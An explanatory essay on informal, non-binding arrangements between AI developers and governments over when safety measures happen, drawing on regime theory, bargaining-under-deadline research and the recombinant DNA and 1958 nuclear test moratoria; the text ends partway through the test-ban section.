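# Informal arrangements between AI developers and governments on the timing of safety measures

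## What makes an informal arrangement a regime

AI developers and governments often settle safety questions through informal arrangements, which are agreements or shared practices, written or not, that are not legally binding. In September 2026, for instance, six technology companies signed a White House accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

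Many of these arrangements concern safety timing, or when safety work happens, and they take three forms. The parties may agree on a review window, the period before release in which a government or an outside evaluator can examine a model. They may agree to pause development if a stated danger appears before the matching safeguards exist (a conditional pause), or to limit the speed of several developers together (pacing). Or a developer may promise to adopt a practice by a certain date, such as publishing a safety framework, a plan that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. All three can delay a developer and let a rival get ahead, so developers have a standing incentive to make promises early and put off keeping them.

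States also make promises that no higher authority will enforce. Scholars of international relations have long studied these promises, and their main tool is the concept of a regime.

### Krasner's four elements

Krasner (1982), in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, defined a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which "actors' expectations converge" in one area of international relations. Most later writers use this definition. When expectations converge, each party knows roughly what the others will do and what they expect of it in return. The principles, norms, rules and procedures may be implicit, so a regime can exist without a signed text. A signed text does not amount to a regime if the parties' expectations don't converge.

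To distinguish the four, suppose that two developers and a government agree that a public testing institute will examine every new frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) before release.

A regime's principles are beliefs about facts, causes and what is right. Here they would include the beliefs that a frontier model might help someone build a weapon and that tests before release can detect this. A developer that accepts the risk but doubts that tests can detect it has little reason to wait for the institute to test its model.

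Krasner defined norms as standards of behaviour in terms of rights and obligations. Here, the developer is obliged to give the institute a fair chance to examine the model, and the institute is obliged to keep what it sees secret.

Rules are specific instructions. The developer hands over the model sixty days before release, say, with its safeguards switched off.

Decision-making procedures are how the parties make collective choices and carry them out. Somebody has to decide whether a test result is bad enough to delay a release, and somebody has to be able to change the sixty-day period. A pledge can look complete without these procedures, and the parties may not notice the gap until a test result is bad.

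For Krasner, principles and norms define a regime, and many different rules and procedures can serve them. The parties can therefore alter rules or procedures within the same regime, but the regime itself changes or disappears if they abandon its principles or norms. In one of his examples, private banks in the 1970s greatly increased their lending to countries that could not balance their foreign payments. This changed the rules for such lending, but it was a change within the regime because the basic norm remained that access to the money should depend on how the borrowing country behaved.

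By the same reasoning, cutting the review window from sixty days to forty is a change within the regime as long as everyone still accepts that developers should wait for review before releasing a model. A developer that releases first, sends the model to the institute afterwards and defends this as its right has rejected that norm. Cases in between are harder to classify, such as a cut to five days when no institute could finish its tests in that time. The rule would formally remain, but the parties might no longer hold the norm behind it.

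Krasner conceded that behaviour alone often cannot show which kind of change has taken place. When the members of the GATT, the postwar trade agreement, allowed special treatment for poorer countries, the industrial countries called it a temporary departure from equal treatment. Representatives of the poorer countries saw the same rules as a step towards a new principle of redistribution. Krasner also described a third possibility, in which the regime only weakens, because its parts no longer fit together or because practice no longer follows them. Secrecy can help distinguish these cases. Governments that bug embassies weaken the norm of diplomatic protection, but they leave it in place by hiding what they do. The groups that seized American diplomats in Iran acted openly and with their government's approval, and Krasner counted that as a challenge to the regime itself. After a missed safety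 deadline, it therefore matters a good deal whether the developer conceals the lapse, apologises for it, or announces that the deadline was a bad idea.

### Why the parties avoid binding agreements

Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, called informal agreements the most common form of international cooperation and the least studied. They can settle high-stakes matters, and one of them ended the Cuban missile crisis. Lipson gave four reasons why states choose them: to avoid a formal and visible pledge, to avoid the political obstacles of ratification, to reach an agreement quickly, and to be able to modify or even renounce it later.

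A government and an AI developer have much the same reasons for keeping an arrangement informal. Neither knows what next year's models will be able to do, so both prefer terms they can rewrite. A legislature may take longer to pass a law than the developer takes to train its next model. Low publicity suits a company that does not want to advertise how its product might be misused, and officials who do not want to fight the legislature over terms they may have to revise within months.

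Informality also makes an arrangement less reliable. Lipson points out that flexible agreements are easier to abandon, in the longer text of the article that Simmons and Steinberg (2007) reprint in abridged form in *International Law and International Relations*. A ratification debate reveals how much support an agreement has and mobilises the officials and private groups who will defend it afterwards. An informal deal loses both benefits because it skips the debate. Easy exit is especially awkward for safety timing, because the developer may well most want to leave just when a delay would do the most good.

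Parties do not always leave an arrangement that is easy to leave. The United States never ratified SALT II, a treaty with the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons, yet both sides restricted certain categories of weapon to stay within its limits, even during President Reagan's arms build-up. Reagan made American restraint depend on Soviet restraint. Although he repeatedly accused Moscow of violations, he kept observing the limits until well after the treaty would have expired. Lipson concluded that the agreement was tacit and "no less an agreement for that".

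### What a regime is supposed to add

Parties that find informal deals convenient could make them one at a time, without a regime. Keohane (1982), in *The Demand for International Regimes*, asked why anyone would first agree on a regime in order to make further agreements within it. His answer, which he expanded in *After Hegemony* (1984), starts from a result in economics. Ronald Coase had shown that independent parties can bargain their way to an efficient outcome, one that nobody can improve on without making somebody else worse off, if the law establishes who is liable for what, everyone has perfect information, and bargaining costs nothing. Under those conditions, the parties can rely on one-off deals and do not need a regime.

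Keohane inferred from this result that a regime is worth having only if at least one of the three conditions fails. In world politics all three fail all the time, and a regime is useful because it partly corrects those failures.

Of the three, information is the easiest to apply to AI. A developer cannot inspect a rival's training runs, but an external evaluator, which tests developers' models or checks their safety controls, could report on both developers. A regime also reduces bargaining, because once the parties have agreed on what counts as a release or a dangerous capability, they need not argue about it again for every model. Regimes do less to establish liability. Keohane wrote that they do not create binding, enforceable liability in any strict sense, and that their members frequently change, bend or break the rules. Members instead get stable expectations and a working relationship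 that helps them adapt.

Without courts to enforce them, informal arrangements depend partly on reputation. Lipson observed that states sign treaties to make their promises more credible by staking their national reputation on them. An informal promise puts less reputation at stake, but parties that expect to need one another's cooperation for years lose more by breaking their word than parties to a single bargain.

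### From states to firms

The theory developed around states, but its definition does not require them, since Krasner's term was "actors". Keohane compared regimes to the "quasi-agreements" that the economist William Fellner had described among the few large sellers in an oligopoly. Such firms can form stable expectations about one another's conduct without a legally enforceable contract, and a few frontier developers could do the same about their release dates. Later writers have applied the term "regime" to groups of companies, such as the major banks during a debt crisis.

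Unlike states, AI developers have governments above them, and a government that invites a company to make a promise can often threaten to legislate if the company refuses. Keohane treated a regime as a voluntary agreement even where powerful actors had narrowed the choices beforehand, and added that parties can choose voluntarily without being equals. A company pledge made under the threat of a law fits that description well. But the threat makes it harder to tell whether the pledge itself has any effect, since a company that keeps it may be responding to the threat and might have behaved the same way without a written pledge.

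### Strange's objection

Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, thought that the concept of a regime did more harm than good. In *Cave! hic dragones* (1982), she argued that regime analysis was a fad, that its central term was imprecise, that it favoured order over change or equity, that it gave a static picture of a moving reality, and that it was rooted in a state-centred view of the world.

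Strange's deeper objection was that power and interest explain what actors do, and that "regime" is a label for the result. In a passage that Krasner quotes, she wrote that the arrangements called regimes are "only too easily upset" when bargaining power or perceptions of national interest change. She also sorted international organisations by purpose. Strategic ones are instruments of a dominant state's policy. Adaptive ones let states keep their autonomy without losing the gains of a world market. Symbolic ones let everyone endorse worthy ideals while governments do as they please. A sceptic about voluntary AI pledges suspects that most of them are symbolic and a few are strategic.

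Defenders of the concept had two replies. In one, Krasner (1982), in *Regimes and the limits of realism*, suggested that a regime may lag behind changes in the forces that produced it. If actors go on behaving as the old regime prescribes after their power and interests have shifted, the regime has an influence of its own. This reply is fair for institutions that last for decades. It is less convincing for AI, because a new model can change the interests of every developer within months, and a lag has to last long enough for somebody to observe it.

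The other reply accepts most of what Strange said about self-interest. Keohane and Arthur Stein, whose articles Krasner introduces, assumed that actors pursue their own advantage, and argued that a regime can still matter when separate decisions would leave all of them worse off than a joint decision. It cannot matter when each actor cares only about the gap between itself and the others, because then one side's gain is always the other's loss. Whether a regime can matter therefore depends on the parties' payoffs, and a small game can show how much.

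### Slow or race

Two developers each choose whether to race or to slow down and finish their safety work. Neither sees the other's choice in time to react. The invented numbers below give one developer's payoff, and the rival faces the same table.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows | 4 | 0 |
| Developer races | 3 | 2 |

Both would like most of all to slow together. The trouble is the 0, which a developer gets if it slows alone. Let *p* be the probability, in the developer's judgement, that the rival slows. The expected payoff from slowing is

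4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*,

and the expected payoff from racing is

3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*.

Slowing does at least as well as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3. A developer that sees a one-half chance of its rival slowing expects 2 from slowing and 2.5 from racing, so it races. If the rival reasons the same way, both end up with 2, even though both wanted the outcome worth 4 and neither wanted to exploit the other. At *p* = 0.8, slowing is the better choice, with an expected payoff of 3.2 compared with 2.8 for racing.

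Game theorists call this an assurance game, and in it information can solve the problem completely, without any punishment. If an evaluator confirms that the rival has stopped a training run, or has handed over its model on the agreed day, *p* may rise from one half to 0.8, and the developer then slows out of self-interest. Keohane had this in mind when he wrote that regimes improve the information available to their members. This works only if the news is good, because a report that the rival is racing lowers *p* and speeds up development.

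Now change one number. Suppose that racing alone brings 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the developer that releases first wins most of the customers. Slowing is still worth 4*p*. Racing is now worth

5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p*.

Slowing is at least as good as racing only if 4*p* ≥ 2 + 3*p*, which requires *p* ≥ 2, and a probability cannot exceed 1. Racing is better by 2 − *p*, which is always at least 1. Even a developer that is certain its rival will slow does better by racing, getting 5 instead of 4. Both therefore race and get 2 each, though they would each have got 4 if both had slowed. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of self-defeating self-interest. The evaluator doesn't help in a single round, because proof that the rival has stopped only confirms that racing will yield 5.

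Changing the payoffs can help. A penalty of 2 on whoever races alone turns the second game back into the first, and any penalty above 1 makes slowing the better reply to a rival that is sure to slow. A deadline may also shift the payoffs by changing what each side gets if they don't reach an agreement in time.

Repeated interaction can deter racing as a penalty would. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *d* that the two developers will play again, and that once either has raced alone, both race from then on. Racing against a rival that slows gains 1 now (5 instead of 4) and loses 2 in every later round (2 instead of 4). The expected number of later rounds is *d*/(1 − *d*), so restraint is worthwhile when 2*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 1, or *d* ≥ 1/3. This threshold is fairly low, and the hope that reputation will restrain developers rests on this calculation. Information is useful here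 too, but only for detecting which developer raced. The argument also depends on developers expecting another round. A developer that believes the winner of this round will be permanently out of reach has a low *d*, so concern for its reputation will not stop it from racing.

Nobody knows which table describes frontier AI, and the answer probably differs from one promise to another. Pledges to publish a safety framework by a certain date look more like the first game, because publishing is a small burden and gives a rival few chances to gain an advantage. Holding back a finished model while a competitor sells its own looks more like the second.

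### The test

An arrangement can have all four elements and still not be a regime, since actors may follow its rules only because the rules suit them. Krasner adopted Robert Jervis's condition that a regime must involve "more than the following of short-run self-interest". Jervis used limited war as an example of restraint without a regime. In Korea the belligerents observed rules such as the one against bombing sanctuaries, but they did so out of short-term calculation, and their behaviour changed when their interests and power did. Under a regime, actors give something up now because they expect others to do the same later, even when nobody has a specific obligation to repay them.

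High compliance rates are not enough to meet this condition. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often comply at high rates because the treaties they write require little more than they would have done anyway. The same can happen with company pledges. If a developer publishes a plan by the deadline but had already drafted it before making the pledge, it has kept its word without showing that the pledge changed its behaviour. It is much better evidence if a developer holds back a finished model, loses sales as a result and can point to no other reason for the delay.

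This strict condition excludes some arrangements worth having. In the first game, an evaluator's report can bring about a slowdown that both developers want once they trust each other. Neither gives up anything in the end, so the arrangement can succeed without meeting the condition. Krasner considered a similar borderline case, the rule that everyone drives on the same side of the road, and doubted that such coordination amounts to a regime if no principles or norms underlie it.

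Whether a pledge, pause or review window amounts to a regime depends on whether all four elements are present, including a procedure for deciding what happens when a test goes badly or a date slips. It also depends on whether the arrangement led any developer or government to act against its own short-term interest.

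## What a deadline does to a negotiation

Nearly every arrangement on safety timing contains a date. The date can determine when the parties agree, but it can also change which side concedes more or leave them without an agreement. Economists and psychologists have studied these effects mainly by having students divide small sums under a time limit. Peace and trade talks provide messier evidence, but the stakes are much higher.

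### Agreement in the final seconds

Negotiators tend to make concessions and reach agreement just before time runs out, a pattern economists call the deadline effect. Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker documented it in *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988). Their subjects bargained in pairs, anonymously and by computer, over lottery tickets that each improved a player's chance of winning a cash prize. If a pair didn't agree in time, both players got nothing. Agreements clustered in the last seconds, and some pairs waited too long. Changing the prizes, or what the players knew about them, had far more effect on how they divided the tickets than on when they agreed.

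Lawsuits follow a similar pattern. *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) cites a sample of civil cases, of which 70% settled in the 30 days before trial and 13% on the day of the trial.

Parties may put off the work until just before a deadline even if they would have settled on the same terms without one, so a late agreement does not prove that the deadline made anyone concede. Whether a deadline favours one side depends on what each side can still do just before it.

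### Who makes the last offer

Suppose two parties take turns making offers on how to divide 100 units. If one side refuses an offer, it makes the next one a round later. Each round of delay reduces the value by a tenth, so 100 units in the next round are worth 90 now (a discount factor of 0.9). If they have not agreed by the deadline, both get nothing. Assume that each party cares only about its own units and accepts any offer worth at least as much as it would get by refusing.

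The game can be solved by working backward from the last round. With two rounds, the second party makes the last offer and can keep all 100. That prospect is worth 90 to it in the first round, so the first party has to offer it 90 and keeps 10.

With three rounds, the first party makes the last offer, so in round two it will not accept less than 90, which leaves its opponent 10. Those 10 units are worth 9 in round one, so the first party offers 9 and keeps 91.

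| Rounds before the deadline | First proposer keeps |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 91 |
| 4 | 18.1 |
| 5 | 83.7 |
| 10 | 34.3 |
| 11 | 69.1 |
| No deadline | 52.6 |

Without a deadline, the proposer faces the same situation in every round and so gets the same share, *x*. A responder that refuses becomes the proposer in the next round and gets *x* then, which is worth 0.9*x* now. The proposer must offer that much, so *x* = 100 − 0.9*x*, and *x* is about 53.

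The last proposer has an advantage because the other side must accept the offer or get nothing. This advantage is large when the deadline is close and smaller the further away it is. One extra round is worth 81 units to the first proposer in a two-round negotiation and about 35 in a ten-round one.

Gneezy and colleagues tested the advantage in a game where a deadline should reverse the outcome. A proposer offered a responder some of 25 tokens, worth five cents each. If the responder refused, the proposer had to raise the offer by at least one token or end the game with nothing for either player. Without a deadline, a proposer who cares only about money should keep raising the offer until the responder gets 24 tokens, since keeping one is better than none. With a deadline, the same proposer can wait until the last second and offer one token, which the responder should accept for the same reason.

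The average accepted offer was 13.34 tokens without a deadline, 11.48 with a three-minute limit and 10.52 with a one-minute limit. The deadline favoured the last proposer, but by two or three tokens instead of the 23 that the theory predicts. People resisted hard bargaining more than the theory assumes. Without a deadline, proposers ended the game after 25 of the 128 refusals of a 13-token offer, even though they lost their own share by doing so. A responder who refused 13 in the hope of 14 could expect only 11.27 on average.

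The deadline had a larger effect when proposers who had failed with one responder could turn to another. The average accepted offer was then 10.60 tokens without a deadline and 8.45 with a three-minute deadline. In the last five games, when the players had experience, the three-minute average was 7.07. A government that can turn to another developer may have a similar advantage if it controls the last offer.

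The deadlines also made agreement less likely. With one responder, the players failed to agree in 38 of 300 games without a deadline (13%), 91 of 450 games with a three-minute deadline (20%), and 99 of 450 games with a one-minute deadline (22%).

### What happens if nobody agrees

In these games, both sides get nothing when time runs out, but real negotiators usually have something to fall back on. The default outcome, what happens if the deadline passes without agreement, determines what each side can hold out for.

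A common benchmark, the equal-gains split, gives each party its fallback plus half of what an agreement adds. Suppose that a government and a developer can share 100 units of benefit if they agree. Without agreement the government gets 20 and the developer 40. An agreement therefore adds 40 units, each side gains 20 of them, and the final shares are 40 and 60. In general, a party's share is

50 + (its own fallback − the other's fallback)/2.

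A party can thus improve its share either by making its own fallback better or by making the other side's worse.

Now suppose the legislature passes a law that will apply to the developer at the deadline unless the two sides agree on something else. The law cuts the developer's fallback from 40 to 10 and leaves the government's at 20. The government's share rises to 55, and the developer's falls to 45. The developer loses 15 units because its fallback is worse, even though the deal is worth the same as before.

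If both sides think there is an even chance that the legislature will postpone the law, the developer's expected fallback is 25, halfway between 10 and 40. Its share is then 52.5, so the law loses half of its effect on the bargain even before any vote to postpone it.

By the same arithmetic, a date that changes neither side's fallback has no effect on the split.

### Why reasonable parties wait

In the alternating-offers model, the parties agree in the first round regardless of when the deadline falls. The model can therefore explain who benefits from a deadline, but not why parties would wait until then to agree.

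Fershtman and Seidmann (1993), in *Deadline effects and inefficient delay in bargaining with endogenous commitment*, assumed that a party that refuses an offer can never later accept a worse one. For example, a government that publicly turns down a thirty-day review window would find it hard to accept twenty days a week later. A developer that foresees this has reason to hold back its thirty-day offer until it is too late for the government to refuse and push for forty. Fershtman and Seidmann showed that both parties delay until the deadline if they are patient enough. Private talks should reduce this delay, because a negotiator can go back on a refusal more easily if nobody else heard it.

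Negotiators may also find it hard to control when their offers arrive. *Bargaining with Deadlines and Imperfect Player Control* (Ma and Manove, 1993) models parties whose offers take a random time to arrive. Each wants its offer to arrive late enough that the other side has time to accept but not to make a counteroffer. The parties stall at first, then make and refuse offers, and agree late if they agree at all. The expected split is close to even, but they sometimes miss the deadline and lose a deal that both preferred to no deal. An offer that must pass through a company's board or several government agencies is similarly hard to time.

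How often talks fail is less clear. *Reaching Consensus Under a Deadline* (2019) cites Ma and Manove for a failure rate above one half, and another study for a rate of at least one third. Ma and Manove's rate comes from a theoretical model and depends on its assumptions about delays. Neither figure is a sound basis for forecasting how often talks between governments and AI developers will fail.

*Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (Fanning, 2016) uses reputation to explain why negotiators reach deals late. Some negotiators will never reduce their demands. Rational negotiators imitate them, hoping that the other side will give way first, and both sides hold out even though neither knows exactly when the deadline will arrive. Safety talks can have this kind of uncertain deadline if the government doesn't know when the developer will be ready to release its model.

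Private information can also delay agreement. William Fuchs and Andrzej Skrzypacz (2013), in *Bargaining with Deadlines and Private Information*, studied a seller who does not know how much a buyer values the goods. The seller lowers the price gradually, and the keenest buyers accept early. At the deadline the seller makes a final offer, which a group of the remaining buyers accepts at once. When failing to agree has worse consequences, more negotiations end in agreement, and a larger share of those agreements come at the deadline. A government that does not know how much a delay would hurt a developer is in the seller's position. It might begin by asking for a long review window and gradually ask for a shorter one, while the developer has reason to exaggerate the harm.

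Better information would therefore help reduce the delay that Fuchs and Skrzypacz described, but it would help much less when parties are constrained by offers they have already refused in public.

### Revealing one's own deadline

Negotiators under time pressure often want to hide it. *Bargaining with Deadlines* (Sandholm and Vulkan, 1999) models a negotiation in which each party has a firm deadline that only it knows. Making any serious offer suggests that a party's deadline is near, so both wait until the earlier deadline, when the party facing it concedes everything.

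*Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines* (Moore, 2004) reports experiments in which negotiators expected that disclosing a final deadline would weaken them, but those who disclosed it got better terms than those who kept it secret. A final deadline ends the talks for both sides, so an opponent who knows about it also has to hurry. An opponent who doesn't know keeps bargaining slowly while the other side rushes to make concessions. Moore's subjects predicted the wrong effect because they overlooked the pressure that the deadline would put on their opponents.

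*Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes* reports a further experiment that varied how good each side's alternatives to an agreement were. Negotiators benefited from revealing their final deadlines whether those alternatives were strong or weak, so the benefit was not limited to people who could easily walk away.

The advice applies to final deadlines but not to time costs. Esade's *Tik tok tactics*, a summary of this research for practitioners, distinguishes the two. When a final deadline passes, every party loses the deal, while the cost of each extra day may fall mostly on one of them. A developer's release date is a final deadline for a review before release, because the government also loses its chance once the model is out. The sales the developer loses during each week of review are a time cost. If the developer discloses the size of that cost, the government learns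 that it can gain by waiting.

Disclosure of a deadline also has to be believable. In a laboratory the experimenter enforces the deadline, but a government may reasonably suspect that a company could postpone its announced release date.

### Haste and the quality of an agreement

In a game designed by Gneezy and colleagues, one side controlled the last offer, and shorter deadlines changed the split. *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines* (Karagözoğlu and Kocher, 2019) let both sides choose when to make offers. Time pressure had little effect on first proposals, concessions or settlements, but fewer pairs agreed on an equal split and more failed to agree at all. The failure rate rose most among pairs whose opening proposals were furthest apart. Together, the two experiments suggest that a shorter deadline does not reliably favour either side unless one of them controls the last offer.

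Unlike a laboratory agreement, which ends when the subjects are paid, a peace agreement has to last. Pinfari (2010), in *Time to agree*, observed that mediators increasingly use deadlines to break deadlocks but tend to neglect how long the resulting agreements survive. Pinfari also noted psychological research suggesting that time pressure can worsen decisions.

Pinfari compared 68 episodes of negotiation and looked closely at four peace processes. In some conditions, low time pressure made agreements more durable because rebel factions could agree among themselves before they faced the government. A rebel leader who signs before settling matters with the other factions may be unable to carry out the agreement. Time pressure helped in talks where mediators carried proposals between the parties, but only when the mediators applied it to a narrow deadlock. Pinfari studied two such talks. The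 1995 talks at Dayton produced the agreement that ended the war in Bosnia, while Israeli and Palestinian leaders failed to agree at Camp David in 2000.

The effect of a deadline is hard to separate from the difficulty of the conflict. Mediators are more likely to set a deadline when talks have already stalled, so agreements made under deadlines might fail more often even if the deadlines did no harm. The finding about rebel factions is more useful than a comparison of success rates because it identifies a cause. It plausibly applies to companies too, since a developer's negotiators may promise a long review window before the people who plan its releases have accepted one.

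### When the parties can move the date

In the earlier two-round game, the first proposer keeps 10 because the other side makes the last offer. In a variant of that game, both parties believe that a refusal in round two will lead, with probability *q*, to a third round in which the first party makes a final offer and takes all 100.

In round two, the first party now expects 90*q* from refusing, so its opponent must offer that much and keeps 100 − 90*q*. This is worth 90 − 81*q* in round one. The first proposer offers that amount and keeps

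10 + 81*q*.

At *q* = 0 this gives the original 10, and at *q* = 1 it gives the 91 of the three-round game. With an even chance of an extension, the first proposer keeps 50.5. A party that expects to do badly at the deadline gains as soon as the other side starts to believe an extension is possible, even if it isn't certain.

A deadline may put little pressure on negotiators when the parties can accept an extension, as in the talks on Iran's nuclear programme. After an interim agreement in November 2013, the deadline for a full agreement was July 2014. The negotiators moved it to November 2014 and then to June 2015, and finished in July 2015. Meanwhile, Iran kept limits on its programme and received some relief from sanctions. The extra time may have allowed a better agreement.

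Members of the World Trade Organization similarly missed their own deadline, the end of 2002, for agreeing on rules for exporting cheap medicines to countries that could not make them. One member had blocked consensus. No penalty took effect when the deadline passed, and that member kept bargaining until the organization reached a decision in August 2003.

### Four kinds of deadline

Four kinds of dates in agreements on AI safety are worth separating, because they differ in what happens when they pass and who can move them.

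**A deadline with a legal default** is a date when a law will start to apply unless the parties agree on something else or the legislature intervenes, as with the dates in the EU's AI Act. Theory predicts that the side the law would hurt more will make real concessions, most of them late. The side that likes the law has less reason to compromise. But if the legislature can postpone the date, a developer can either concede or lobby for a delay, and will prefer whichever is less burdensome. Its concessions should shrink as postponement becomes more likely, even well before any vote.

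Some deadlines are set by an event. At the Seoul summit, for example, companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next AI summit, in Paris. Hosts can rarely move a summit, and nobody wants to arrive with nothing to announce. But failure usually brings only embarrassment, which the parties can avoid by agreeing on less. In theory, then, the parties should reach an agreement on time but leave the hardest questions vague or send them to a working group. This is in effect an extension, but it doesn't look like one because the parties still meet the date. Once the event is over, the pressure disappears until the next one.

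**Self-imposed deadlines.** In an earlier working paper, *Bargaining with Deadlines and Random Delays*, Ma and Manove distinguished dates that somebody else imposes from dates that a party adopts and credibly commits to. The difficulty is making the commitment credible. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued that a negotiator can gain by visibly giving up the freedom to concede, since the other side must then accept the position or lose the deal. A party that can withdraw its deadline without consequence has not given up that freedom.

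The effect of a deadline depends on who can set it. Ozyurt (2015), in *'Take it or Leave it' Offers*, modelled negotiators who can build a reputation for obstinacy, one of whom can also set a deadline for leaving the talks. That option led to a single, efficient outcome. In *Bargaining with Endogenous Deadlines*, the parties' choices determine both the deadline and how much value is lost after it. The outcome there can be inefficient, and always is when the players become very patient. The two models also differ in other assumptions, so comparing them does not show whether self-imposed deadlines improve efficiency.

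A company's promise about its own conduct, such as publishing a safety framework by a certain month, is a weaker use of the same device because the company sets the date and can usually extend it alone. It will probably meet the date if the promise is easy to keep and postpone it if the promise is burdensome, unless customers, employees or officials would penalize the delay.

Campaigners, scientists or funders may call for an agreement by a date without controlling what happens if the parties miss it. If the date doesn't change what each party can fall back on without a deal, bargaining theory gives no reason to expect different terms, and the parties can let the date pass without asking for an extension. Outsiders with money or authority are harder to ignore, but their dates may suit their own schedules better than the negotiation. A peace mediation specialist interviewed in Eurac Research's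 *It takes as long as it takes* complained that international organisations fund projects and set deadlines without realising how long a peace process takes. Calabuig, Cunyat and Olcina (2007) considered negotiators who know that a government may at any time impose a date after which they can no longer agree. An outsider with that power can make its deadline binding, because parties who miss it are left without an agreement.

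A public demand could still affect whether developers slow in the earlier assurance game, where each would slow only if it thought its rival was at least two-thirds likely to do the same. With a shared date, every developer knows when to expect the others to act, and seeing a rival prepare before then could raise a developer's estimate to two-thirds. If the date passes and nobody has slowed, the next demand will probably raise developers' estimates less.

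## Two earlier voluntary moratoria: recombinant DNA and nuclear tests

Nuclear powers in 1958 and molecular biologists in 1974 stopped work they could have continued, without a binding agreement. Both pauses ended long ago, so their outcomes are known.

### The Berg letter

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. At a conference in June 1973, the biochemist Herbert Boyer described an enzyme that made the joining much easier, and the participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The academy turned to Paul Berg of Stanford. Berg had already postponed an experiment in 1971, after a colleague objected to his plan to put DNA from a tumour-causing monkey virus into a gut bacterium (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

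In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues) asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. Type 1 would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that those strains did not already have. Type 2 would link DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself, such as the small rings of DNA found in bacteria. The usual host for such work, *E. coli*, lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, so a dangerous gene might spread. The eleven signatories asked only for caution in experiments that joined other animal DNA to bacterial DNA.

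The signatories set no end date for the pause, which was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them. Meanwhile, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, was to set up a committee to write guidelines, and an international meeting was to take place early in 1975. The signatories conceded that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments would suffer.

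Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, wrote that everyone observed the moratorium. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reached the same conclusion. Nobody inspected the laboratories, however, so the claim can only mean that no breach came to light. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama gave some direct evidence of restraint a month after the letter appeared, when he told the signatories that he was stopping Type 1 experiments he had already begun. Biologists would also have had little reason to break the moratorium secretly, because they get credit for a discovery only by publishing it. The request was modest, and according to Grace, the signatories kept their list short partly so that others would accept it.

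### The last morning at Asilomar

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. David Baltimore, an organiser, opened by telling them they would discuss a summary statement on the last morning, and that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

Agreement looked unlikely. On the second day James Watson, who had signed the letter, called for an end to the moratorium, and Maxine Singer asked him what had changed in six months. The same day Sydney Brenner promoted "biological containment", which meant using microbes too weak to survive outside the laboratory. This gave the participants a way to restart research without relying entirely on sealed rooms, which were scarce.

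On the third evening a panel of lawyers spoke. Roger Dworkin explained how courts might hold scientists liable for injuries, and suggested in passing that the Secretary of Labor might end up with authority over their research. Fredrickson thought the lawyers' predictions made the scientists more determined to finish writing the rules themselves. In bargaining terms, the lawyers had made the default outcome look worse, because a scientist who disliked the proposed rules now had to compare them with rules that outsiders might write.

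The organisers drafted a statement overnight and handed it out in the morning. The final session began at 8:30, and Berg had until noon. He hoped to avoid a series of votes, but Brenner asked the meeting to say whether it agreed that the pause was over and work should proceed with appropriate safeguards. A large majority agreed. The participants then argued about how much containment each kind of experiment needed. When the lunch bell rang, Berg called for a show of hands on the whole statement. Stanley Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing its wording. He, Watson and Joshua Lederberg were among the four or five who voted against it.

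Anyone who objected to a particular rule had to accept the organisers' whole package or vote it down, because no time was left for a counterproposal. The deadline also produced agreement on the main point before the details were ready. Six weeks later, Berg was still circulating rewritten sections and waiting for others to arrive in the mail, according to *What Else!* (1975), his memo to his fellow organisers. *Science* published the final version in June. Grace reports that some participants were unhappy with how far it departed from the text they had voted on. She also relays Henry Bourne's claim, based on the accounts of Cohen and Boyer, that the atmosphere made people afraid to vote as they believed. The recorded dissent does not settle whether he is right, because famous scientists like Watson and Lederberg had less to fear than most.

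The day after the vote, an NIH committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. NIH released full guidelines on 23 June 1976. They set four levels of containment, from basic laboratories for organisms considered harmless to ones with airlocks and protective clothing. Scientists who ignored the guidelines risked losing their NIH funding. Grace describes companies as following the guidelines voluntarily. But according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, federal agencies used their regulatory powers to compel the few private laboratories in the field to comply, so the companies' behaviour is weak evidence that goodwill alone is enough to secure compliance.

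Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills on recombinant DNA research between 1976 and 1979, but none passed. In January 1979 NIH relaxed the rules for work with *E. coli* because no such experiment had done any harm.

### Stopping nuclear tests without a treaty

Western and Soviet experts meeting in Geneva agreed in August 1958 on a system for monitoring nuclear tests. President Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed its own. The talks opened on 31 October. A week later Eisenhower (1958), in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, complained that Soviet tests were continuing. Those tests soon stopped, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union refrained from testing while they negotiated a permanent ban.

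The main obstacle was detection. An explosion in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris that other countries can detect, but an underground explosion may leave only a tremor. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Meeting* from December 1959, the Geneva experts had based their estimates of what their system could detect largely on a single underground test.

The LBJ Presidential Library's *Comprehensive Test Ban* (2025), a formerly secret American paper, describes the disagreement that followed. The United States held that seismic signals alone could not distinguish a significant number of underground explosions from earthquakes, so it wanted a limited number of on-site inspections each year. The Soviet Union replied that each country's own instruments were enough.

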